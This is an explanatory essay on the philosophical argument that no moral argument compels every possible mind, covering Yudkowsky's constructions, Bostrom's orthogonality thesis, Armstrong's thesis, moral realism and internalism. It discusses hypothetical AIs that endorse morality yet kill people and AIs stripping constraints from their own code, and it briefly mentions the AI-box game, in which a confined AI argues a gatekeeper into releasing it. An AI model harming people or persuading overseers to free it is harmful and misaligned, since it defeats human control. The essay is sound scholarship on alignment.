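# The argument from possible minds that no moral argument compels every mind

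## What do these arguments claim, and who disagrees?

The argument from possible minds belongs to the philosophy of artificial intelligence and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Its conclusion is that no moral argument, however good, would move every mind that could exist. For any such argument, some possible mind, perhaps a very capable one, would follow each step and act no differently. Three writers developed the idea between 2008 and 2013: Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, and Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. All three argued against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the correct morality for itself and then act on it.

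We can imagine a machine that recites the best argument anyone has against killing people, answers objections to it and repairs its weak premises, then kills everyone in the building because they were in the way of something it was making. Leonard Dung (2024) uses nearly the same case in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, where a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly beyond humans in intellect, affirms that killing is wrong and turns all humans into paperclips without hesitation.

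Such a machine would show that the argument did not stop it, but people disagree about whether it would show anything more. Yudkowsky would treat it as an example of the general fact that an argument's effect on a mind depends on how the mind works. A philosopher who thinks that morality is part of reason could conclude from the same killings that the machine was irrational, which would not weaken the argument. Other philosophers would deny that the machine ever judged killing to be wrong and say that it had only learned to use the words.

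### Two senses of "compel"

Much of this debate depends on what "compel" means. An argument causally compels a mind if it actually produces assent or action in that mind. A mind is rationally required to accept or do something if it would be irrational not to, whether or not it complies. Suppose a man believes that the pharmacy closes at six and that it is now seven, but sets off expecting to find it open. Logic requires him to expect a locked door, but nothing made him expect one, and nobody thinks his mistake counts against logic. A belief can also be caused without being rationally required, as when a jingle produces a belief that no argument supports.

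Yudkowsky writes in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, on the site Read the Sequences, that compulsion "is a property of minds that process arguments". He is talking about what causes a mind to accept an argument, and in that sense it is hard to deny that some possible mind would stay unmoved. A claim about what reason requires a mind to accept is much stronger. It says that some mind could reject a sound moral argument with no fault in its reasoning, and describing a mind that rejects the argument does not by itself establish that.

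The two senses are easy to confuse, and opponents of the argument confuse them too. András Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, argues that if logicians can formally verify the philosopher Alan Gewirth's proof of morality, any artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be subject to it. He compares this with geometry, where no AGI, whatever its goals, can square the circle with ruler and compass. But the comparison seems to fail, because even if it were proved that agents must respect one another's rights, an agent could still violate those rights and be inconsistent. Kornai concedes as much when he lists the difficulties for his programme. He writes that an agent that ignores a strong argument only contradicts itself, and that "the pain so inflicted is relatively mild", since people live with contradictions all the time. If the proof succeeded, it would establish a rational requirement,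 but the safety guarantee he wants needs causal compulsion.

### The terms of the dispute

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (also on Read the Sequences, and dated 25 June 2008 by the *Mind Space* page of the forum LessWrong), Yudkowsky draws it as a sphere in which all of humanity fits into one tiny dot, since members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. He says that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates how similar human minds are with the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem far apart to us because we are used to comparing people only with other people, but their brains are nearly identical in design.

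A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. People mostly file tax returns to stay out of trouble, so filing is not a final goal of theirs. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Instrumental rationality is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. A burglar who learns the guard's rounds, brings the right tools and leaves by the one door without a camera has a lot of this skill, and his bad goal doesn't make him any less skilled. Bostrom means roughly this by "intelligence", and much of his argument depends on that definition.

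Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) gives the example of Nigel, who has made a promise. For realists, the claim that he ought to keep it purports to report a fact, just as the claim that Nyx is a black cat does, and it is true if things are that way. Some realists claim only this much. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes this minimal realism from robust realism, which adds that the facts are objective. The dispute about machines concerns robust realism, on which a fact about killing would hold whatever the machine thought of it.

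Moral rationalism ties morality to reason. Noell Birondo, in *Rationalism in Ethics*, describes a strong version, on which a person who is morally obliged to do something always has the strongest reasons, all things considered, to do it. On the weak version, she has some reason to do it, but other considerations, such as prudence, might outweigh it. Michael Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, likewise defines rationalism as the view that moral facts entail facts about reasons for action. The version that bears on minds unmoved by moral argument also holds that violating a moral requirement is a failure of rationality. On this version, someone who breaks a serious promise to save himself a short walk makes a mistake similar to that of the man walking to the pharmacy. This additional claim needs its own defence, because a person can fail to act on a reason without being irrational.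 A man in a house with a gas leak has a reason to leave, but if he cannot smell the gas, he is not irrational to stay.

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act to be required brings some motivation to do it. On this view, a woman who sincerely judges that she ought to give to famine relief feels at least some pull towards giving, even if she ends up spending the money on herself. Externalists reply that the pull depends on a desire she might lack. They point to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements and is utterly indifferent to them. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist either lacks competence with moral concepts or is not speaking sincerely, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells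 the judge he knows he did "wrong".

Moral realism does not entail internalism, and neither view requires that moral knowledge override every other motive. The philosopher J. L. Mackie read Plato as holding that anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else she wants. If moral realism made that claim, a single mind that grasped the moral facts and was unmoved by them would refute it. But according to the encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping morality's requirements produces overriding motivation, and realists need not think that moral facts motivate everyone regardless of their psychology. So a realist can accept that the killing machine is possible.

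### The three arguments

Yudkowsky (2008) makes the most general claim, that for every argument, moral or otherwise, at least one possible mind does not accept it, however convincing people find it. He argues from the number of possible minds and from the fact that minds are physical systems, which someone could in principle build to respond differently. He concludes that validity cannot consist in persuading all physically possible minds, but he does not infer that nothing is valid or justified. His claim would hold even if the only minds that rejected an argument were stupid ones, and nobody worries much about failing to persuade those.

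Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) holds that intelligence and final goals can be paired in almost any way, so that in principle a very clever agent could want nearly anything, and so could a stupid one. ("Orthogonal" here means that the two vary independently.) If this is right, the mind that is unmoved by the argument against killing might also be better than any human at planning and prediction. Bostrom states the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality, and he allows that such an agent might not be "fully rational" in some richer sense. He takes no stand on whether there are objective moral facts.

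Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower thesis in more detail. He writes that Bostrom's version is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants above all to be less efficient will not stay efficient for long. His own version says that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are not unmanageably complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also argues that humans, if they can build AI at all, could build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and he offers a series of constructions for doing so. His main target is the convergence thesis, the claim that all superintelligences built by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. In a draft he posted online, he described this target less formally as the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right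 morality and everything will be fine". There he set the paper the modest aim of forcing people who think this to offer positive arguments for it instead of treating it as the default.

### Who disagrees

Yudkowsky gives Marc Geddes and the novelist John C. Wright as examples of people who believe in a moral principle that nobody needs to program, because any AI must arrive at it. Wright spent tens of pages of the last book of a science-fiction trilogy on a morality that must persuade any AI. Yudkowsky also lists John K. Clark, Richard Hollerith (with a question mark) and himself as of 1996 among those who don't claim there is such a principle but hope that an AI free of flawed human masters will find its own way to virtue.

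Armstrong's opponents are more academic. Besides Kornai, he cites M. R. Waser, who holds that any AI will tend towards certain moralities, given some mild initial constraints. He also cites an online text by J. Müller. A looser form of the belief is probably much more common. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Simon Myers and Jim Everett describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems would become more moral as their performance improved.

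The assumption is intuitive, since people who reason well about other things should reason better about ethics too. In a summary of his paper for the blog New Work in Philosophy, Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Armstrong finds instead that the politics and ethics of great scientists varied widely, and his list of those who behaved in evil ways includes the physicist Philipp Lenard, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Neither observation settles much, because both rest on striking cases, all of them human, and human minds occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds.

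A more rigorous argument for the same hope, which Dung takes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, draws on metaethics. If there are objective moral truths, and they are knowable, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% did the same for internalism. The argument needs both views, however, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. If so, fewer metaethicists hold both views than the roughly 27% expected if the two were independent.

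Dung's main objection is that internalism is too weak to support the argument. Internalism is a thesis about what counts as a moral judgement. It implies that the killing machine's statement "killing is wrong" was not a sincere judgement, but the machine still killed the people in the building. Many internalists also hold only that a sincere judgement brings some motivation, which stronger desires can override, so a machine might sincerely judge that killing is wrong and kill anyway.

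Philosophers who derive morality from reason are a different sort of opponent. Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard, who works in the tradition of Kant, try to show that any agent who acts for reasons at all commits itself to moral requirements. They were writing about what agents must accept, not predicting how machines would behave. Kornai's paper combines the two kinds of opposition, because he hopes to derive such a prediction from Gewirth's requirement.

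### Possible, buildable, likely

Discussions of the orthogonality thesis often confuse the claims that a brilliant machine with no interest in morality is possible, that someone could build one, and that someone will. These claims are different. For example, a bridge of solid gold is possible, and a rich enough government could perhaps build one, but it is very unlikely that anyone will.

Bostrom's thesis is about possibility. He says in a footnote that it does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, including one that respects human beings. His thesis also implies that a benevolent superintelligence is possible. Armstrong goes further and argues that people could build such machines, though he grants that his arguments do not "prove" this and settles for the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals.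 He does not argue that immoral machines are likely. He writes that the first AIs will come from particular teams using particular methods, which will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. For designers, his thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals.

Even if nearly all possible minds are indifferent to human beings, the minds engineers build may not be, because engineers do not pick from mind design space at random. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, so a system with high general intelligence would tend to acquire both abilities. Dung points out that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, read strictly. Railton's suggestion, if true, would still weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe.

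The three arguments therefore achieve more against some opponents than others. A single possible exception refutes Wright's claim that any AI must be persuaded. Someone who expects the machines people build to be moral can accept that such an exception is possible and ask how probable it is. A rationalist who says only that the killing machine would be irrational can consistently accept that it is possible, that people could build it, and even that they probably will.

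## How does Yudkowsky argue that every argument leaves some possible mind unmoved?

In his essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky gives two arguments that no argument persuades every possible mind. First, he argues from the number of possible minds that, for any argument, at least one must be unpersuaded. Second, he describes how to start from a mind that accepts an argument and build a very similar one that doesn't. The counting argument establishes almost nothing by itself, but the construction succeeds if we grant one premise about what counts as a mind.

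Yudkowsky begins with how people react to the conclusion. Some don't mind it, because they already think of "murder is wrong", and even "the sky is blue", as somebody's personal opinion. Others find it intolerable, because they think that if even one mind could never accept that the sky is blue, the sky's colour would be a matter of opinion. Yudkowsky accepts that such a disagreement could last forever, but he denies that it turns facts into opinions.

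### Counting minds

Yudkowsky considers only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits (0s or 1s) or fewer. There are two to the trillionth different descriptions a trillion bits long, a number with about 300 billion digits. He says that any claim about all of these minds has two to the trillionth chances to be false, and that any claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. "Every mind accepts this argument" is a claim about all of them, so it looks very likely to be false.

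The word "chances" suggests a calculation, although Yudkowsky doesn't carry one out. Suppose each of $N$ minds independently has a probability $p$ of rejecting some argument. The probability that they all accept it is then $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a billion and there are a trillion minds, this is about $e^{-1000}$, or less than $10^{-430}$. But the calculation works only if $p$ is greater than zero. If something about minds rules out rejecting the argument, $p$ is zero and $(1-p)^N$ equals 1 however many minds there are. So we would already have to know that a mind could reject the argument, which is the point in dispute.

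A much smaller set makes this easier to see. There are eight strings of three bits: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The claim that they all contain fewer than four 1s has eight chances to be false, in Yudkowsky's sense, but it is true of every string because each has only three digits. Likewise, no string of a trillion bits contains more than a trillion 1s. The claim that every three-bit string contains a 1 also has eight chances to be false, and it fails only for 000. Both claims cover the same number of strings, so that number can't explain why one is true and the other false. The explanation depends on what follows from being a three-bit string.

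A commenter under the original post made a similar point, noting that the numbers from one to a trillion are all positive and asking whether the definition of a mind might likewise require all minds to accept certain arguments. Yudkowsky had included a restriction the day before that post, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, where he says that for almost any "logically consistent" property we care to imagine, some mind has it. That version is much more plausible, because it rules out contradictory descriptions such as a three-bit string with four ones. But it also makes counting minds unnecessary, since any consistent description of a mind already describes a possible mind. And moral rationalists would dispute that a fully rational mind can be consistently described as grasping a sound moral argument and ignoring it.

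Geraschenko (2016) raised the best-known mathematical example of this kind with Yudkowsky in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a discussion on Arbital, an online reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation (60, for example, is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5), even though there are infinitely many whole numbers. It would therefore be wrong to infer that one of them must have two factorisations "because there are so many integers". Geraschenko thought that the space of minds is like the integers, vast but not arbitrary. He suspected that mathematicians could prove that sufficiently high cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

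He also showed that the count can lead to a conclusion its supporters reject. An agent has circular preferences if, for example, it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Supporters of the orthogonality thesis had told Geraschenko that such preferences aren't goals. But the size of mind design space is just as much a reason to think a powerful agent could have circular preferences as to think one could want paperclips.

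Yudkowsky conceded most of this. He replied that the counting argument was the first of six on the site's page about orthogonality, each stronger than the last, and that by itself it might be "too crude to do more than act as an intuition pump". (An intuition pump is a thought experiment that changes how a question strikes us without proving an answer.) Treating it as complete, he wrote, would prove far too much, including circular preferences. He thought the later arguments, such as one about whether an agent would choose to change its own goals, did not have this defect. Geraschenko was not persuaded that they showed the thesis was true of the agents we ought to care about.

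Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* repeats the count with a million bits instead of a trillion. It calls the argument "exceptionally generic", since the same reasoning would apply equally well to any property of a mind, but still considers it weighty. That seems fair against an opponent who generalises from himself. Yudkowsky thinks people feel they know what any mind would do because they imagine themselves in its place. If a man's only reason for believing that every AI would see that killing is wrong is that he sees it himself, he is generalising from one human being to an enormous range of designs, and the size of that range should make him less confident. But Kornai relies on a proof, which we would have to examine however many minds there are.

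### The little gray man

The construction doesn't depend on how many minds there are. Yudkowsky starts from the idea that a mind is a physical system, so that every belief, decision and movement happens somewhere in it. He imagines a mind with a transistor that puts out +3 volts when the mind assents to a persuasive argument. We can set out the rest in steps:

1. Take any argument that some mind accepts. (If no mind accepts it, there is nothing left to show.)
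2. In that mind, assent is a physical event, such as the transistor's putting out +3 volts at time T.
3. Someone could build a second system just like the first, except for a trapdoor under the transistor. At time T a little gray man climbs out of it and sets the output to −3 volts.
4. The second system meets the same argument and does not assent.
5. The second system is a mind.
6. So some possible mind meets the argument and does not assent.

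A few extra components could do what the gray man does. Building such a mind would break no law of physics, and the method works for an argument on any subject, so Yudkowsky's conclusion covers mathematics and science as well as morality.

Anyone who denies steps 3 and 4 must hold that the argument itself could stop the gray man. Yudkowsky mocks this idea by imagining a little blue woman, whom nobody built into the system, climbing out of nowhere and strangling the gray man because the argument is so compelling. One commenter asked how the two figures differ, since something might cause the blue woman to appear too. An engineer could build her into a system, and that system would then assent. But the engineer could also leave her out, and a universally compelling argument would need her to appear in every system, including those that contain nothing that could produce her.

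Yudkowsky's recipe gives a separate exception for each argument rather than one mind that no argument could persuade. A mind with a gray man under one transistor might accept every argument but one. The machine that recites the case against killing and then kills everyone in the building needs a broader change, because a different moral argument might otherwise stop it. An engineer might put the gray man between the machine's moral conclusions and its plans, where he could block every such conclusion. The reasoning behind Yudkowsky's version seems to support this one too, provided that the result is still a mind.

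Yudkowsky doesn't argue for that proviso, which is step 5, and commenters under the original post questioned it. One of them imagined a copy of his own mind running on a computer, attached to a small device that listens for the question "is the sky blue?" Whenever the device hears that question, it resets the copy to the state the copy was once in after hearing "is the sky green?" The commenter said he would call only the copy a mind, and would treat the device as something outside it. We could describe the gray man in the same way. The original mind is still convinced, but somebody under the floor tampers with its output, so the output doesn't show that the mind disagrees.

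The construction can meet this objection in part, because the gray man can do more than reverse a signal. He can interfere with whatever assent consists in, so that the system never stores the conclusion, uses it in later reasoning or acts on it. It is then much harder to find a convinced mind inside the system. But we still need to know what a mind is, and Yudkowsky doesn't define the word. He counts human brains as minds, but not everything that pursues a result effectively. He classes natural selection as an optimisation process that is not a mind, and he says that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent with infinite computing power, arguably isn't one either, since it couldn't recognise itself in a mirror. He is also impatient with people who say that anything that doesn't think as they do is "by definition" not a mind.

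In a comment under *A Priori*, another of his essays, Yudkowsky says that he can always build a tape recorder that plays "Two and two make five!" forever. No argument will change the tape, but a tape recorder isn't a mind, so it doesn't show that every argument leaves some possible mind unmoved. The gray man is a better example because the system around him can follow an argument all the way to the system's last transistor.

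If "mind" has its everyday sense, which covers stubborn, confused and brainwashed people, step 5 is plausible and the construction proves what Yudkowsky says it does. One commenter complained that nobody had ever denied the conclusion in this sense, since we meet irrational minds every day. The commenter wrote that the view worth attacking is that some arguments would move any sufficiently rational mind. To refute that view, Yudkowsky would have to claim in step 5 that the second system is a rational mind, and nothing in the construction supports that claim.

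The construction explains why Yudkowsky calls compulsion a property of minds and not of arguments. Both systems receive the same argument and only one assents, so the difference must lie in the systems. His claim is slightly overstated, because a single mind accepts some arguments and rejects others, so compulsion also depends on the argument. But he is right that it depends partly on the mind, and that is enough to rule out an argument that would persuade anything at all.

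### The ghost and the rock

Yudkowsky thinks that people resist this conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of reasonableness inside every mind that is separate from the mind's workings and that any valid argument will convince. Someone who imagines an AI this way thinks of programming it as giving orders to a servant, who may refuse any he finds unreasonable. If minds had such a core, there might well be universally compelling arguments, because an AI programmed to be cruel would hear the argument, or work it out alone, and the ghost would overrule the code.

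Yudkowsky answers that the code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to receive it. In *Ghosts in the Machine* he applies this to one of the most common reactions to Friendly AI, his term for AI that its designers have made benevolent. People tell him that an AI that can rewrite its own code will simply remove any constraints on it. He asks where that decision would come from. If the AI removes a constraint, something in its existing code led it to do so. A programmer could write an AI that reviews its own code and objects to parts of it, but the code doing the review would also be the programmer's.

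A commenter called Roko, who described himself as a moral realist at heart, suggested telling an AI a great deal about what humans consider right and wrong and letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked him what code would run while the AI made that judgement, and where the code would come from. Roko gave a good answer. He said that some code would be running, and that other code might have written it, influenced by data from the world. The chain would lead back to a programmer at a keyboard, though not in a way any human could follow. He added that if we already knew what the code was, the AI wouldn't be smarter than us.

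Roko's account doesn't depend on a ghost in the machine. He can accept that minds are entirely physical and still expect some AI designs to discover moral truths that their designers missed. The diagnosis therefore counts against people who think that any AI would do this, whatever its code, but not against people who think that a well-designed one would. Another commenter, who posted as Unknown, expected programmers to give an AI the assumptions and ways of arguing that they themselves find acceptable, so that its moral conclusions would be acceptable to them too. This prediction about programmers could be true even if every argument leaves some possible mind unmoved.

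Yudkowsky calls the philosophical version of the ghost the ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness. This student begins with no assumptions at all. We might hope to convince the student of a belief by justifying it, then justifying whatever we relied on, and continuing until we are relying on nothing. Yudkowsky says that taking every assumption out of a mind would give us a rock rather than this student.

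In *A Priori*, Yudkowsky argues from modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". A mind that doesn't carry out the rule can accept both premises and never draw the conclusion. In *Created Already In Motion* he adds that we can't repair such a mind by telling it the rule. His example is the Tortoise from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Suppose a system stores the sentences "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet", but does nothing with them. We could add a third sentence, saying that if the first two are true, the streets are wet, but the system would store that too, without concluding that the streets are wet. A fourth sentence about the first three wouldn't help either. The system needs a process that derives new sentences from the ones it stores, and adding a sentence doesn't supply that process. Yudkowsky therefore says a mind must be "created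 already in motion".

This seems right, and it means nobody can justify anything by persuading a listener who assumes nothing. One commenter asked how Yudkowsky was any better off than a religious believer who relies on faith, since both start from assumptions they can't defend to such a listener. Yudkowsky replies in *A Priori* that a brain can produce accurate beliefs even though natural selection, rather than argument, created it.

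Gewirth and Korsgaard derive morality from reason by arguing from the commitments of agents who already act for reasons. A rock has no such commitments, so it can't be a counterexample to their arguments. Even if every mind must start with something, it doesn't follow that minds could start with anything.

### Two minds and a barrel

In Yudkowsky's other example, two minds that nobody has tampered with watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Both revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. One mind concludes that the next ball has a 5/7 probability of being red, and the other concludes 2/7. They differ only in their priors, the probabilities they held before the first draw.

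The 5/7 comes from Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) states the general form, in which the probability of another success after $r$ successes in $m$ trials is $(r+1)/(m+2)$. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, applies the rule to a coin that has landed heads 4 times in 30 flips and gets a 5/32 chance of heads on the next flip. For the barrel, the rule gives $(4+1)/(5+2) = 5/7$.

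Behind the rule is a particular prior. The mind assumes that every ball has the same unknown probability $p$ of being red, and treats all values of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. To find the probability of another red ball, we take the chance of drawing four reds, a white and then a further red, averaged over all values of $p$, and divide it by the averaged chance of drawing the original five:

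$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{5}(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{4}(1-p)\,dp} = \frac{1/42}{1/30} = \frac{5}{7}$$

Yudkowsky doesn't say what the other mind believes, but we can supply a prior that gives his figure. Suppose that it is certain that the barrel began with 6 red and 6 white balls, and that nobody puts a ball back after drawing it. After four reds and a white, 2 red balls and 5 white ones remain, so the probability of red is 2/7. If the balls came out in the order red, red, white, red, red, the two minds would have given these probabilities that the next ball was red:

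| Balls drawn so far | Laplace's rule | Certain of 6 red and 6 white |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| red | 2/3 | 5/11 |
| red, red | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| red, red, white | 3/5 | 4/9 |
| red, red, white, red | 2/3 | 3/8 |
| red, red, white, red, red | 5/7 | 2/7 |

The two minds agree before the first draw, but each red ball makes one of them expect more reds and the other expect fewer. Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* has a similar case, with an urn of ten balls drawn without replacement. After three reds in a row, a mind that knows the urn began with 5 red and 5 white balls expects red with probability 2/7. A mind whose prior leads to Laplace's rule expects it with probability 4/5. Both minds assume that no balls are put back, so their disagreement must come from their beliefs about how the urn was filled.

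Bayes's rule doesn't determine which mind predicts better, because that depends on what is in the barrel. If the barrel began with six balls of each colour, the mind that follows Laplace is badly wrong about the next draw. If it is full of red balls, the other mind will expect white more and more strongly, until after the sixth red it is certain of white. It would then have given a seventh red ball probability zero, and updating on that ball by Bayes's rule would mean dividing by zero. A comment under *Priors as Mathematical Objects* compares Bayesian consistency to five maps of a city that agree with one another but may not match the city.

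A mind could have a prior that favours nothing, giving equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten balls. After three reds, 128 of these sequences are still possible, and the next ball is red in 64 of them. The probability of red is therefore still 1/2, as it is after any other run of draws. *Inductive Bias* says that a mind with this prior never learns anything. Such a mind is close to a mathematical version of the empty philosopher.

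According to Yudkowsky, many philosophers call Bayesian reasoning arbitrary, or even unscientific, because someone can construct a prior that leads from given evidence to any conclusion. He thinks they are again asking for an argument that would persuade the empty student. His reply answers anyone who wants a method with no starting assumptions, but it doesn't show that all priors are equally good. Yudkowsky himself says the mind that arrives at 2/7 may be less "reasonable", though he puts the word in quotation marks.

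The barrel is in one way a better example than the gray man, because no outside part interferes with the second mind's reasoning and it applies Bayes's rule correctly, so nobody can say that the real mind inside it was convinced. But someone can still say that a rational mind would not be certain of six and six without evidence. If rationality requires only following the rules of probability, both minds are rational, but if it also restricts a mind's priors, the second may not be. The example also concerns what to expect from a barrel, so it would take a further argument to show that a mind could differ from us about killing without any error in its reasoning.

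### Human minds, and Yudkowsky in 1996

Yudkowsky concedes that some sequence of arguments might compel any neurologically intact human. His example, which he marks as a joke in a footnote, is the argument he uses to make people let an AI out of its box. This refers to a game in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. The concession does little to weaken his claim, because human brains share one design. We would learn something about that design from an argument that moved every human, but nothing about minds in general. His conclusion also leaves ordinary moral argument much as it was, since people trying to persuade one another don't need to persuade every mind that a trillion bits could describe.

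Yudkowsky is gentler with people who only hope for a virtuous AI, as he did in 1996, than with those who dream of commands that no advanced mind can disobey. He says the hope comes from virtue, because people who hold it admit they are too flawed to teach an AI, but that it rests on a mistaken idea of freedom. James Andrix, a commenter on the original post, defended a similar view. He thought any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI with no other goals would adopt his own moral principle, which was roughly to increase its ability to think about morality. But he explained this by saying that an AI whose decision process produces no goals should be designed to think harder. The principle would then come from the designer, and an AI without it might do nothing.

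Richard Hollerith, another of the hopeful people whom Yudkowsky had named, at first thought that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man and belabouring the obvious. In his posted reply, however, he agreed that it is foolish to launch an AI in the hope that it will figure out morality afterwards, because its creators "cannot escape the need to make a real moral choice". He added that he had probably not realised until he read the essay that Yudkowsky's own early FAQ on the meaning of life had the same defect.

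## Does the same reasoning undermine mathematics and science?

If an unpersuaded mind showed that morality is subjective, it would show the same about arithmetic, because Yudkowsky's gray man can block assent to a sum as easily as to a moral argument. Some of Yudkowsky's readers missed this. In the LessWrong post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), Chris Hallquist recalls pointing it out to a commenter, who was baffled and replied that of course mathematics and science have universally compelling arguments.

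Hallquist found the original essay short of concrete examples and collected some from Yudkowsky's other writings. One is a mind that doesn't use modus ponens. Another never learns, like the mind that gives equal probability to every sequence of balls from the urn. A third reasons counter-inductively, so the more often something has happened, the less it expects that thing to happen again. It therefore takes the past failures of its method as a reason to keep using it.

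We can build a mind of this third kind by reversing Laplace's rule, so that after $r$ successes in $m$ trials it gives another success a probability of $(m-r+1)/(m+2)$ instead of $(r+1)/(m+2)$. After 1,000 sunrises in 1,000 mornings, a mind that follows Laplace expects another with probability 1001/1002, and the reversed mind expects one with probability 1/1002. This breaks no law of probability, since a mind can consistently adopt any rule that assigns a probability to the next outcome after every possible history. Pointing to the reversed rule's record wouldn't change this mind either, because if the rule had failed 1,000 times in a row, the mind would give it a 1001/1002 chance of succeeding next time. The past success of our own method is a reason to trust it only for someone who already reasons as we do.

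### Carroll's Tortoise

Deduction looks safer than induction. But Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue that the author of *Alice in Wonderland* published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, shows that no amount of argument will make a listener deduce anything if he doesn't already do it. The Tortoise takes a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
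- (B) Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise describes two readers who would not accept Z. One agrees that Z follows from A and B but doubts that A and B are true. The other accepts A and B but not the claim that if they are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him, logically, to accept Z.

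Achilles first asks him to accept the claim that the second reader rejects:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees as soon as Achilles has written it down. Achilles says that he must now accept Z, because if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, and that he might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. So Achilles takes a second step:

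- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D too, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it!" The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds it to the notebook as E. Some months later, the Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

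None of these additions makes the argument stronger. A and B already entail Z, and C is only the claim that they do. Because C has this form, D is true whatever A, B and C are about, so accepting D commits the Tortoise to nothing new about triangles. However many hypotheticals Achilles writes down, he can always form another. The Tortoise fails to draw the conclusion, and adding sentences to the notebook cannot draw it for him. Engel (2004), in *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise*, reports that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle took the lesson to be that inferring is a matter of knowing how to do something. On this view it resembles knowing how to swim, which nobody learns just by memorising true statements about swimming.

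The Tortoise's stubbornness gives us no reason to doubt Euclid. Achilles has confused the claim that A and B can't both be true without Z with the claim that anyone who accepts A and B will accept Z. The Tortoise is a counterexample only to the second. Nor does the entailment alone show that he *should* accept Z. If he had just measured the two sides and found one longer, he might do better to give up B.

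Yudkowsky extends the point from belief to action in *Created Already In Motion*, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that pulling a toddler off train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It might correctly infer that pulling this toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing, unless it has some process that turns "X is fuzzle" into doing X. Adding the belief that doing fuzzle things is fuzzle would not supply that process. A commenter objected that the regress starts again, since the mind would need a second process telling it to run the first. Someone replied in the thread that a process simply runs, without telling the mind anything.

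A moral argument can therefore fail because the mind doesn't draw the conclusion, or because it draws the conclusion but doesn't act on it. The Tortoise has only the first problem, because the argument about the triangle doesn't require him to act.

### From "not universally persuasive" to "not objective"

Hallquist had heard of people citing the lack of universally compelling arguments as a decisive refutation of moral realism. Their reasoning must go roughly like this:

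1. For any moral argument, some possible mind would be unpersuaded.
2. A claim is objective only if some argument for it would persuade every possible mind.
3. So no moral claim is objective.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which proves too much. Applied to the Tortoise and the reversed mind, step 2 would also make Euclid's proposition and tomorrow's sunrise matters of opinion. Hallquist used to be disturbed that some young-earth creationists might never change their minds, whatever evidence they saw. He now thinks that such minds are certainly possible, whether or not any human has one, but that their possibility is not evidence about the age of the earth.

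Step 2 also fails its own test, because some possible mind would reject every argument for it, as would many human minds. Ballantyne (2013), in *Knockdown Arguments*, discusses the claim by philosophers David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen that there are no knockdown arguments in philosophy. If they are right, anyone who relies on step 2 should expect that there is no knockdown argument for their own view that morality is subjective.

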